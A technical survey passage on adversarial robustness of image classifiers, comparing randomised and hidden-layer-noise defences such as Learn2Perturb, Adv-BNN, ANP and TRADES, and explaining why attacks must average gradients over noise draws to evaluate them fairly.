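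Jeddi and colleagues also ran PGD with gradients averaged over 80 noise draws, and Learn2Perturb kept 53.3% accuracy against PNI's 48.7%. PNI did better under a transfer attack, which used PGD examples built on an adversarially trained network without noise. It scored 58.3% against Learn2Perturb's 56.8% with the ResNet-20, and 68.0% against 65.6% with the ResNet-18. Learn2Perturb's lower clean accuracy accounts for most of this gap, so the two methods are about equal here. Learn2Perturb did better again under a few-pixel attack, which uses no gradients and searches by trial and error for one to three pixels to change. With three pixels changed, Learn2Perturb kept 61.9% accuracy against PNI's 58.1% with the ResNet-20, and 53.9% against 35.4% with the ResNet-18. Noise in the output scores can mislead this search, as it can with ZOO.

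## How a randomised network must be attacked

Noise can mislead a gradient attack just as it misleads a search through output scores. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, which changes on every pass through a noisy network. An attacker who computes the gradient once gets it for one draw of the noise, but the network will classify the image with another. The attack can then fail even if some image within the perturbation bound would fool the network almost every time.

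What the attacker wants to raise is the average loss over the noise. If $\eta$ stands for all the noise in the network $f$, the gradient of that average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from $k$ draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_\eta\big[L(f(x;\eta),y)\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f(x;\eta_j),y)$$

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used this method, called expectation over transformation, to break several randomised defences. The attacker knows the weights and the noise distribution, but not the noise values the network will draw.

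Suppose the gradient at one pixel averages 0.1 and varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging 100 draws cuts the standard deviation to 0.1 and raises this to 84%, and averaging 1,000 draws raises it to 99.9%. If every pixel behaves like this, an FGSM step based on one draw moves 54% of the pixels the right way and 46% the wrong way, so it achieves only 8% of the possible first-order rise in the loss. A step based on 100 draws achieves 68%.

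PGD computes a new gradient at every step, so it might seem to average out the noise by itself. That depends on the stride. Take a stride of a quarter of epsilon, as in Mądry and colleagues' training attack, and one draw per step. The pixel drifts towards the correct edge of its allowed range, but short runs of wrong moves carry it back, and clipping cancels any progress beyond the edge. In the long run its average position is only 26% of epsilon in the right direction, however many steps the attacker takes. With 100 draws per step it is 94%. A stride of one fortieth of epsilon brings the single-draw attack up to 86%, but only after several hundred steps. (All this assumes that the average gradient stays the same as the image moves.)

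### Stochastic activation pruning

Athalye and colleagues examined nine ICLR 2018 defences claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradients that are missing, random or too unstable to follow. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

One of the six, stochastic activation pruning, randomises the hidden layers. On each pass it zeroes activations at random, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. The original paper tested it only against a single-step gradient attack. Athalye and colleagues used an iterative attack, summing the gradient over ten random draws at each step, and fixed a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at an epsilon of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031 (about 4/255 and 8/255).

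Because a random network might classify some of these images correctly on another try, Athalye and colleagues repeated the count, treating an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 was still below 10%. The same altered images kept fooling the network, so the noise had made adversarial examples harder to find but had not removed them.

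They got a similar result for a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image before classifying it. The paper proposing this defence reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of resizing patterns, and described an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Sampling new patterns at each step, without covering them all, reduced accuracy to 0% by the same ten-out-of-ten count.

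Stochastic activation pruning was tested here without adversarial training, so its collapse does not mean that Parametric Noise Injection or Learn2Perturb would collapse too. Both train on PGD examples, which gives a network some robustness even without noise. Attacking them with averaged gradients shows how much robustness the noise adds.

He and colleagues' five warning signs of misleading gradients also come from this paper:

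- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger epsilon does not raise the attack's success rate.

Athalye and colleagues caution that the list of signs may not cover every case, and the pixel example shows how it could miss a noisy network. The single-draw attack gets much further with many steps than with one (26% against 8%), and a larger epsilon still helps it, so neither sign would appear even though the attack is working at about a quarter of its full strength.

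### Adv-BNN

*Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) combines random weights with adversarial training. It uses a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Ideally, the weights would follow the posterior, the distribution implied by the training data and a prior assumption about them. Computing the posterior exactly is impractical, so the paper approximates it with an independent Gaussian for each weight, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. This gives every weight its own noise strength and doubles the number of parameters.

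Each training update has three steps:

1. PGD builds an attacked copy $\hat x$ of each image, with newly drawn weights at every step.
2. The network draws weights again and computes its loss on $\hat x$, plus a penalty.
3. Gradient descent updates the means and the standard deviations.

The penalty measures how far the learned distribution is from the prior, a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s_0$. For one weight it is

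$$\log\frac{s_0}{\sigma_i}+\frac{\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2}{2s_0^2}-\frac12$$

The logarithm grows without limit as $\sigma_i$ approaches zero, which discourages training from removing the noise. For a weight with mean zero, the penalty is zero when the standard deviation equals $s_0$ and 1.81 when it is a tenth of $s_0$. In practice, Liu, Li and colleagues scale the penalty down for small datasets and large networks, where the full penalty can be too strong.

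To classify an image, the network averages its class probabilities over 10 to 20 passes. The table shows the accuracies that Liu, Li and colleagues reported under PGD, with epsilon on a 0-to-1 scale. STL-10 has larger images, 96 by 96 pixels, and only 5,000 training images.

| Dataset and training | Clean (%) | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 80.3 | 58.3 | 31.1 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
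| CIFAR-10, Adv-BNN | 79.7 | 68.7 | 45.4 | 26.9 | 18.6 |
| STL-10, adversarial training | 63.2 | 46.7 | 27.4 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| STL-10, Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 51.8 | 37.6 | 27.2 | 21.1 |

At an epsilon of 0.035 (about 9/255), Adv-BNN led by 14.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 on STL-10. On a 143-class subset of ImageNet, it kept 39.3% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.01, compared with 23.0% for adversarial training. Without adversarial training, a Bayesian network, whose weights are random, was no more robust than an ordinary one.

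These figures depend on how well PGD works against random weights. Liu, Li and colleagues drew new weights at each step and argued that the noise would cancel out over many steps by the law of large numbers. They cited Athalye and colleagues, who had instead averaged several draws within each step. When Liu, Li and colleagues raised the number of steps from 20 to 1,000, accuracy hardly changed, and they concluded that extra effort gains the attacker almost nothing. The single-draw attack in the pixel example also levels off, at 26% of epsilon, so a plateau is weak evidence that no stronger attack exists.

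### Zimmermann's re-evaluation

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, took the published STL-10 networks and attacked them with the averaged gradient:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathbb E_\eta\big[\nabla_x L(f(x^t;\eta),y)\big]\Big)$$

He does not state how many draws he averaged. Each attack ran for 150 steps, beyond which extra steps did not make it more successful, and the network averaged 40 passes for each prediction. He also retuned the adversarial training of the non-random network, which made it more robust than the baseline Liu, Li and colleagues had reported.

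| Training (STL-10) | Clean (%) | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN trained on the averaged attack | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

The non-random network gives the same gradient every time, so its accuracies under ordinary PGD are the ones to compare with the averaged columns. (The second 31.2 in the last row may be a copying error.)

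Adv-BNN's reported lead at a perturbation size of 0.035 was 10.2 points. The averaged attack removed 7.3 points of this and retuning the baseline removed another 3.2, which left Adv-BNN 0.3 points behind. At 0.07, the reported lead was 14.1 points, and Adv-BNN ended up 2.2 points behind. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from the weak attack, and much of the rest from a weak baseline.

However, retuning lowered the baseline's clean accuracy from 63.2% to 53.9%. At 0.035, Adv-BNN was as robust as the retuned baseline, and its clean accuracy was six points higher. Compared with the original baseline, Adv-BNN under the averaged attack was 2.9 points more robust at 0.035 but 3.3 points less accurate on clean images. All three networks could lie on the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, in which case the random weights add little that tuning could not. Zimmermann's comparison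 includes only one retuned baseline, which is not enough to test this.

Zimmermann also trained Adv-BNN on examples from the averaged attack. Under that attack, the new network kept 31.2% accuracy at 0.035 and 13.4% at 0.07, better than both of the others. It beat the retuned baseline by 0.6 and 2.6 points, and this is the fairest comparison in the table because the two networks' clean accuracies were within a point of each other. Zimmermann says such a small advantage may come from the choice of training settings.

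The improvement over the original Adv-BNN makes sense, because training against a weak attack makes a network resistant only to that attack. Athalye and colleagues saw the same problem in thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. It had been combined with adversarial training against an attack that handled the encoding poorly. Under a better attack, the network's accuracy was 30%, compared with 47% for PGD adversarial training without the encoding. Training on averaged gradients takes much more computation. With ten draws, seven-step PGD needs 70 gradient computations per update instead of seven, which cancels the usual computational advantage of noise over heavier defences.

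Zimmermann tested only STL-10 because the published code for the other datasets had faults, so his results leave the CIFAR-10 claim unchecked. They do show that the test to look for in other papers is an attack that uses many draws of the noise. Jeddi and colleagues' attack with 80 draws is therefore stronger evidence about Learn2Perturb than He and colleagues' attack with 100 steps is about Parametric Noise Injection.

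### What a vanishing gradient proves

There is also a theoretical argument that Bayesian networks resist attack without adversarial training. It assumes that real images occupy only a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. Training determines a network's behaviour on that surface but leaves it largely undetermined elsewhere.

If two pixels are always equal in the training images, the output of the function $x_1+x_2+c\,(x_1-x_2)$ on those images does not depend on $c$, so the data cannot determine $c$. An attacker can exploit this by making the pixels unequal. With $c=5$, raising one pixel by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the output by 1. But a network with $c=-5$ fits the data equally well. If the posterior gives both networks the same probability, their responses to the attack cancel when the ensemble averages its outputs.

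*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) presented as a theorem that, with unlimited data, a sufficiently large network and an uninformative prior, the gradient of the loss averages to zero over the posterior at almost every point on the surface where the data lie. The argument pairs each network with a twin that has the opposite gradient. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), an extension by the same group, describes the earlier result as a conjecture. The existence of a twin is not enough, because the networks with a given gradient must also have the same total probability as those with the opposite gradient. The 2022 paper proves that the average gradient of the network's output is zero in directions off the surface, but only for infinitely wide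 networks, the exact posterior and data that lie on a flat surface, such as the line of equal pixels.

Even where the theorem holds, it covers only points on the surface. An attack leaves the surface as soon as it changes the image, and PGD with a random start begins off it. A network that is easy to fool can also have a zero loss gradient. If a single network with $c=5$ fits its target exactly under a squared-error loss, the gradient of that loss is zero because the loss cannot fall below zero. The attacker can still change the output by 1 with the same small step.

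In a real network the average gradient is small but not zero, and FGSM and PGD use only its sign. Bortolussi and colleagues concede that a tiny gradient with a meaningful sign could still guide an effective attack, and that their theorem guarantees protection only against gradient-based attacks. They also note that the variance of the gradient generally does not vanish. The attacker needs the most draws when the average is small and the variance is large. If the true gradient in the pixel example were 0.01 instead of 0.1, averaging 50 draws would give the right sign only 53% of the time.

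The experiments used 50 draws and tested small networks on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.1 and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, at 0.05. Some networks used the same Gaussian approximation as Adv-BNN, and others used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method whose draws approach the exact posterior.

| Network | MNIST clean (%) | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST clean (%) | Fashion-MNIST, PGD |
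|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.4 | 33.4 | 89.1 | 41.0 |
| Bayesian, Gaussian approximation | 97.4 | 50.8 | 86.2 | 58.1 |
| Bayesian, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 91.4 | 86.4 | 82.8 | 63.9 |

The networks closest to the exact posterior did best, as expected from the theory, although they were the least accurate on clean images. The attacks may have been too weak, since PGD took only 15 steps. Bortolussi and colleagues also found that the black-box attack ZOO did worse against the Bayesian networks, but very small gradients hamper ZOO too, because it has to estimate them.

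Later work contradicts the claim that Bayesian networks are inherently robust. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found in *Attacking Bayes* that even fairly simple attacks succeed against these networks, including those trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They also identified conceptual and experimental errors in earlier papers claiming such robustness. A vanishing average gradient is therefore better understood as a reason attacks may fail than as evidence that adversarial examples are absent.

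### Noise with a guarantee

A certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a given bound can alter the network's prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. With a certificate, there is no need to judge whether an attack was strong enough. Noise in a hidden layer can provide one, under a condition that the methods described so far do not impose.

Lecuyer and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, borrowed the idea from privacy research. Differential privacy adds noise to a calculation on a database so that changing one person's record barely changes the distribution of the results. Their method, PixelDP, treats a change to the pixels like a change to a record. In its simplest form, it ensures that a permitted change can multiply or divide the average probability of any class by at most $e^c$, where a smaller $c$ means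 a stronger guarantee. At worst, the leading class's probability $p_1$ falls by that factor while the runner-up's $p_2$ rises by it, so the prediction is safe whenever

$$p_1 > e^{2c}\,p_2$$

With $c=0.5$, the required ratio is 2.72. Average probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20 meet this requirement, so the image is certified. Averages of 0.55 and 0.30 do not, although the image may still be safe in practice. The network estimates these averages by classifying the image many times with new noise, so a rigorous certificate must also allow for sampling error.

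How much noise this takes depends on where the noise goes. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) restates the rule for Laplace noise, a distribution with heavier tails than the Gaussian. For an attack of size $\rho$, the scale of the noise is

$$b=\frac{\Delta\,\rho}{c}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the sensitivity of the layers before the noise, meaning the largest factor by which they can stretch a change in the image. This is the Lipschitz constant of those layers. In the two-layer toy network, $\Delta$ is 1 for noise on the input, 3 for noise after the first layer and at most 4.5 for noise after the second. Noise after the first layer must therefore be three times as large as noise on the input to give the same guarantee.

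If nothing limits $\Delta$, no fixed amount of noise is enough, because an attacker's small change to the input could grow through the layers until it is much larger than the noise. During training, PixelDP therefore constrains the layers before the noise. The layers after the noise need no constraint, because the guarantee also holds for anything computed from the noisy activations. This favours adding the noise at a shallow layer, so that fewer layers need constraining.

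Learn2Perturb and Parametric Noise Injection do not bound how far an attacker can move a layer's output, so their hidden-layer noise gives no guarantee of robustness. Random Self-Ensemble also adds noise to the image itself, where the sensitivity is 1, so that noise could in principle support a certificate.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

For defences without a certificate, the usual standard is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced it to remove settings that researchers might choose badly, such as PGD's step size. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the usual loss and the other a loss based on the gaps between class scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest successful change, and the fourth, Square Attack, is black-box. The attacks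 run in sequence, each on the images the previous ones failed to break. The variety helps because some attacks fail badly on certain networks, and two attacks with similar success rates may break different images.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, used AutoAttack to build a public leaderboard of defences. The leaderboard excludes randomised networks by requiring the same image to produce the same output every time. Croce and colleagues explain that noise makes standard attacks much less effective, and that even averaging gradients is sometimes not enough. A random network can also classify the same image differently on different runs, which makes robust accuracy hard to define. They accept that randomness can improve robustness and say they would lift the restriction if a reliable standard test became available. The rule was still in the project's description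 in June 2026, according to a copy stored by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. According to the same description, some defences that break the rules have provable guarantees.

The leaderboard therefore offers no direct comparison for Parametric Noise Injection, Learn2Perturb or Adv-BNN, but it shows how much deterministic defences have improved. In 2021 the best network on CIFAR-10 at epsilon 8 had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. By July 2026 the best of 98 networks had reached 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Learn2Perturb's 56.1% with a ResNet-18 is about 19 points lower, even though it comes from seven-step PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack. Part of the gap arises because the 2026 leader is a much deeper and wider network, so the gap does not measure the value of noise. A fair comparison still requires training a network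 of the same size with and without noise, and attacking both versions with averaged gradients.

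## Adversarial noise in the hidden layers

Noise computed from the gradient can be added only during training. The trained network then always gives the same output for the same image, so PGD can attack it without averaging over noise draws. However, each noise vector requires computing a gradient, which is the part of adversarial training that takes the most compute.

### Layer-wise adversarial training

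Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2017), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, avoided this expense by reusing gradients that training had already computed. Their method adds a storage layer to each convolutional block. When the network back-propagates the loss for one mini-batch (the group of images behind a single weight update), each storage layer keeps the sign of the gradient that reaches it. On the next mini-batch, it adds those signs to the activations:

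$$\tilde h_c^{\,t}=h_c^{\,t}+\epsilon_c\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{h_c}L^{\,t-1}\big)$$

Here $c$ indexes the blocks and $t$ the mini-batches, and the noise strength $\epsilon_c$ scales with the range of the gradients in block $c$. Storing the noise takes some memory but needs no extra passes through the network. The layers that store it are removed after training.

Each image therefore gets noise computed for the image in the same position in the previous mini-batch. With ten classes in shuffled order, the two images have different labels about 90% of the time. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa wanted this, because they expected a gradient from another class to push the activations towards a wrong answer. That reasoning is doubtful, because the stored gradient raises the loss on the earlier image. If that image was a cat, the gradient pushes the activations away from "cat". In a network that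 only had to tell cats from dogs, this would usually make a dog easier to recognise.

In a small four-layer network with ordinary training, adding noise from stored gradients to all the hidden layers cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.4% to 21.7% at a strength of 0.1, while FGSM on the image cut it to 41.6%. Applying the stored gradients to the image alone had almost no effect. These results don't show that hidden-layer noise is the stronger attack, because it could act at several layers instead of one, and a strength of 0.1 isn't comparable between pixels and activations.

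The method was mainly meant to improve accuracy on clean images, and it did. It raised the accuracy of a 56-layer ResNet from 91.5% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.2% to 71.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It raised AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet from 56.1% to 59.2%. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa also added the noise to a VGG network one group of layers at a time, starting from the shallow end. Clean accuracy was 89.4% without noise, 89.5% with noise in only the first group, and 91.3% with noise in all of them. Most of the gain came when the noise reached the deeper layers, as Szegedy and colleagues had reported for their own adversarial perturbations.

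Robustness followed a different pattern. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at three strengths.

| Training | Clean (%) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 67.5 | 41.2 | 34.7 |
| FGSM on the images | 88.7 | 86.4 | 81.4 | 77.1 |
| Current gradients in the hidden layers | 90.9 | 87.8 | 79.7 | 69.9 |
| Stored gradients in the hidden layers | 91.2 | 88.0 | 79.1 | 68.4 |

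Stored gradients did nearly as well as fresh ones, which supports the shortcut. But against the larger attacks, noise in the hidden layers gave less protection than training on FGSM images. An experiment on a two-layer network suggests why. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa computed how strongly its hidden activations respond to changes of the image in different directions. Training on FGSM images weakened the response in every direction, while hidden-layer noise mainly weakened it where it was already weak, rather than in the strong directions that an attacker uses.

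All these tests used FGSM, and resistance to FGSM need not carry over to PGD. The method did badly in a later comparison by Liu and colleagues, who attacked a ResNet-18 with PGD examples built on other networks. It kept 58.3% accuracy, against 87.4% for PGD adversarial training. (They abbreviate it to LAT, which now usually stands for latent adversarial training, a separate method for language models.)

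### Adversarial Noise Propagation

Liu and colleagues' own method, Adversarial Noise Propagation or ANP, computes the noise from the same mini-batch that receives it. They expected gradients from the same images to work better than borrowed ones. With noise $r_m$ added to the activations of layer $m$, the next layer computes

$$h_{m+1}=\phi_{m+1}(h_m+r_m)$$

and training solves a min-max problem over the noise in all the layers:

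$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r}\;\big(L(F(x;\theta,r),y)-\eta\,\|r\|_p\big)\Big]$$

$F$ is the whole network and $r$ collects the noise vectors. The inner maximization searches for noise that raises the loss, subject to a penalty on the noise's size weighted by $\eta$. PGD adversarial training has the same form but perturbs only the image.

The gradient for the noise comes free with back-propagation. Since $r_m$ enters the network only through the sum $h_m+r_m$, a small change to $r_m$ has exactly the same effect as a small change to $h_m$, and the two gradients are equal. Back-propagation already computes the gradient for $h_m$ on its way to the weights, working from the deepest layer towards the input:

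$$g_{m-1}=g_m\,\frac{\partial h_m}{\partial h_{m-1}}$$

One backward pass therefore gives the noise gradients for every layer at once. Each layer keeps its noise in a register and updates it $k$ times per mini-batch, starting from zero:

$$r_m^{t+1}=(1-\eta)\,r_m^{t}+\frac{s}{k}\,\frac{g_m^{t}}{\|g_m^{t}\|_p}$$

The first term shrinks the old noise a little, and the second adds a step of fixed size $s/k$ along the current gradient, so after $k$ steps the noise in a layer cannot exceed the overall size $s$. Liu and colleagues write $s$ as epsilon, but it is unrelated to the pixel bound of an attack.

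This limit matters more than the penalty in the objective, because the loss in a ReLU network can keep rising roughly linearly as the noise grows. If it rises faster than the penalty, the inner maximum is infinite. The update also doesn't quite match the objective, which penalises the length of the noise, while the factor $1-\eta$ corresponds to gradient steps on a squared-length penalty.

The toy network from the first section illustrates the update. The input (1, 1) gives activations of (3, 3) after the first layer. If the two final values, (4.5, 4.5), are class scores and the first class is correct, both classes have a probability of 0.5 and the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is (−0.5, 0.5). Multiplying by the transpose of $W_2$ gives the gradient at the first layer, (−0.25, 0.25). Dividing this by its Euclidean length, 0.354, gives (−0.707, 0.707). With $s=0.3$, $k=3$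 and $\eta=0.1$, the first step adds a tenth of this vector. The table continues the calculation with the weights held fixed.

| Step | Noise after layer 1 | Length of noise | Class scores | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | (4.500, 4.500) | 0.693 |
| 1 | (−0.071, 0.071) | 0.100 | (4.465, 4.535) | 0.729 |
| 2 | (−0.134, 0.134) | 0.190 | (4.433, 4.567) | 0.763 |
| 3 | (−0.192, 0.192) | 0.271 | (4.404, 4.596) | 0.794 |

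The noise lowers the first neuron and raises the second, which moves the scores towards the wrong class.

The actual algorithm also updates the weights at each of the $k$ steps, so it computes noise for one set of weights and applies it to the next. ANP saves time because each backward pass computes gradients for both the noise and the weights, whereas PGD adversarial training with seven steps uses seven backward passes for the attack and one for the weights. Liu and colleagues say the method adds no substantial computation. This is true per weight update, but with $k=3$ the network still processes each mini-batch three times.

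In the printed algorithm, no weight update follows the last forward pass. If the code followed this exactly, the last and largest noise would never affect the weights, and the method with $k=1$ would reduce to ordinary training. But Liu and colleagues report that networks trained with $k=1$ were nearly as robust as those given FGSM adversarial training, so their code presumably does something slightly different. They also found that $k=3$ worked much better than $k=1$.

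Training adds the noise between a layer's matrix multiplication and its ReLU, and leaves the images unchanged. Neither the registers nor the noise are used at test time. Because the noise is added to activations, it can produce combinations of them that no permitted change to an image could cause. Part of the training then defends against attacks that can't happen, and it may miss the image changes that do the most harm after passing through several layers.

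### Testing the claim to outperform other defences

In the abstract of the 2021 journal version, Liu and colleagues claim that ANP "significantly outperforms various adversarial defense methods". On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 network (13 convolutional layers), ANP had 91.7% accuracy on clean images, almost the same as ordinary training (92.1%) and far above PGD adversarial training (83.1%). Under white-box PGD at epsilon 8, its accuracy was only 28.9%, compared with 41.4% for PGD adversarial training. ANP did better under the Carlini-Wagner attack, with 48.1% compared with 42.4% for PGD adversarial training.

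The PGD result is a better measure of ANP's robustness than the Carlini-Wagner result. The Euclidean form of the Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on how much it changes an image. With large enough changes, it should fool the network on every image, so the 48.1% accuracy depends on when the search stopped or how large a change counted as a success. PGD has a stated limit, and the ANP network misclassified at least 71.1% of images changed within that limit.

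ANP's better black-box results mostly reflect its higher accuracy on clean images. On PGD examples built on other networks, the VGG-16's accuracy was 84.4% with ANP and 85.5% with PGD adversarial training. Under the other four transfer attacks, ANP led by 0.1 to 3.2 points, though it was 8.6 points ahead on clean images. The 85.5% is higher than the adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean images, which suggests that these attacks were very weak or that the two test sets differed.

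On MNIST, ANP and PGD adversarial training each scored 59.1% under white-box PGD at an epsilon of 0.2. That is low for PGD adversarial training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 96.0% under 40-step PGD at the larger epsilon of 0.3. The architectures differ, but a gap this large suggests that Liu and colleagues compared ANP with poorly tuned PGD adversarial training. They concede that ANP was slightly weaker than PGD adversarial training under PGD on ImageNet.

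### TRADES and the price of robustness

ANP loses robust accuracy but keeps clean accuracy, so comparing it only with PGD adversarial training doesn't show whether it is a better method or a different compromise. Zhang and colleagues' TRADES is useful here because a single setting moves a network along this trade-off.

Zhang and colleagues split a network's error under attack into two parts. The natural error counts images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The boundary error counts images that it classifies correctly but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change can push them across:

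$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Accuracy on clean points and accuracy under attack can conflict. If the classes alternate along a line in bands of width epsilon, a classifier can be perfect on clean points, but an attacker can make it wrong every time by moving each point into a neighbouring band. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without the attack, so its error under attack is lower.

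TRADES trains on one term for each part. In the form that Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) use in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, the loss is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The cross-entropy term CE measures the error on the clean image. The KL divergence measures how far the class probabilities move when the attacked image replaces the clean one, and it does not depend on the correct label. Suppose the probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) for the clean image and (0.6, 0.4) for the attacked one, and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy is then 0.105 and the KL divergence is 0.226, so with $\beta=6$ the total loss is 1.46. PGD adversarial training uses only the cross-entropy on the attacked image, which is 0.511.

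The attack inside TRADES has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image. At the clean image, the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

On CIFAR-10 with a wide 34-layer ResNet and an epsilon of 0.031 (about 8/255), TRADES with $\beta=6$ had 84.9% accuracy on clean images and 56.6% under 20-step PGD. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% and 47.0%. Running the attack on the TRADES network for 1,000 steps lowered its accuracy only to 56.4%. With a smaller ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues varied $\beta$:

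| β | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 4 | 82.9 | 50.3 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

ANP's 91.7% clean accuracy and 28.9% robust accuracy are close to the first row. The networks and attack settings differ, so a two-point difference means little, but ANP's high clean accuracy and modest robustness are about what TRADES gives when $\beta$ is very small.

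Zhang and colleagues' figures also help to explain the reversal under the Carlini-Wagner attack. With $\beta=1$, their wide network had 88.6% accuracy on clean images and 84.0% under that attack. With $\beta=6$, it had 84.9% and 81.2%. Under 20-step PGD, the network did worse with $\beta=1$ (49.1%) than with $\beta=6$ (56.6%). A Carlini-Wagner attack that leaves more than 80% of images correctly classified is weak, and networks with higher clean accuracy tend to score higher under a weak attack. ANP's 5.7-point lead over PGD adversarial training fits this pattern, since its clean accuracy was 8.6 points higher.

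Robustness figures for TRADES can be misleading when $\beta$ is small. Li and colleagues trained TRADES networks on CIFAR-100 and checked whether accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. With $\beta=1$, it was in all ten runs at every batch size and learning rate they tried. With $\beta=6$, it was in at most one run in ten. At intermediate values, the result could depend on the random seed. Two networks trained with $\beta=3$ and identical settings had 24.4% and 28.7% accuracy under PGD, but 20.3% and 10.4% under AutoAttack, so the network with the higher PGD accuracy was about half as robust under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues attribute the inflated PGD accuracy to misleading gradients, which weaken the attack. As a remedy, they add Gaussian noise to the training images whenever a measure of the attack's progress crosses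 a threshold.

The problem was more common on harder datasets, so it may be milder on CIFAR-10, but the 26.5% at $\beta=0.1$ could still be too high. ANP's 28.9% could also be too high, because Liu and colleagues' white-box attacks on it all used gradients.

### Combining ANP with other training

ANP adds noise to the hidden layers without changing the loss or the images, so it can be combined with other forms of adversarial training. Liu and colleagues tested it with two of them, again using a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

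| Training | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 83.1 | 45.3 | 41.4 |
| The same with ANP | 82.0 | 46.9 | 44.3 |
| TRADES | 83.2 | 47.9 | 47.6 |
| TRADES with ANP | 82.1 | 48.5 | 49.8 |

In the last row, the iterative attack, PGD, was weaker than the one-step attack, leaving 49.8% of the images correct against 48.5%. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign. PGD with enough steps should do at least as well as a single step, so either it must have been badly tuned or the network's gradients gave it poor directions. A fair comparison uses the lower figure for each network, 48.5% with ANP and 47.6% without it, which reduces the gain from 2.2 points to 0.9.

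This gain came with a 1.1-point loss on clean images. Zhang and colleagues got a similar trade-off from TRADES alone when they raised $\beta$ from 3 to 4, which gained 0.6 points under attack and lost 0.9 on clean images. A larger $\beta$ may therefore have achieved the same result here without ANP.

The result with PGD adversarial training is better evidence for hidden-layer noise, because the gain was 2.9 points for the same loss of clean accuracy, which is more than that trade-off would give. Both combinations also gained slightly (1.7 and 1.1 points) under a separate attack at epsilon 4 that moves along the decision boundary. Liu and colleagues don't report how much any of these figures varied across training runs.

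### Corruption and random directions

ANP's clearest advantage is against noise that isn't designed to fool the network. Liu and colleagues tested it on two sets of altered CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-10-C contains common corruptions such as blur and Gaussian noise at five levels of severity, and CIFAR-10-P contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which the disturbance changes gradually.

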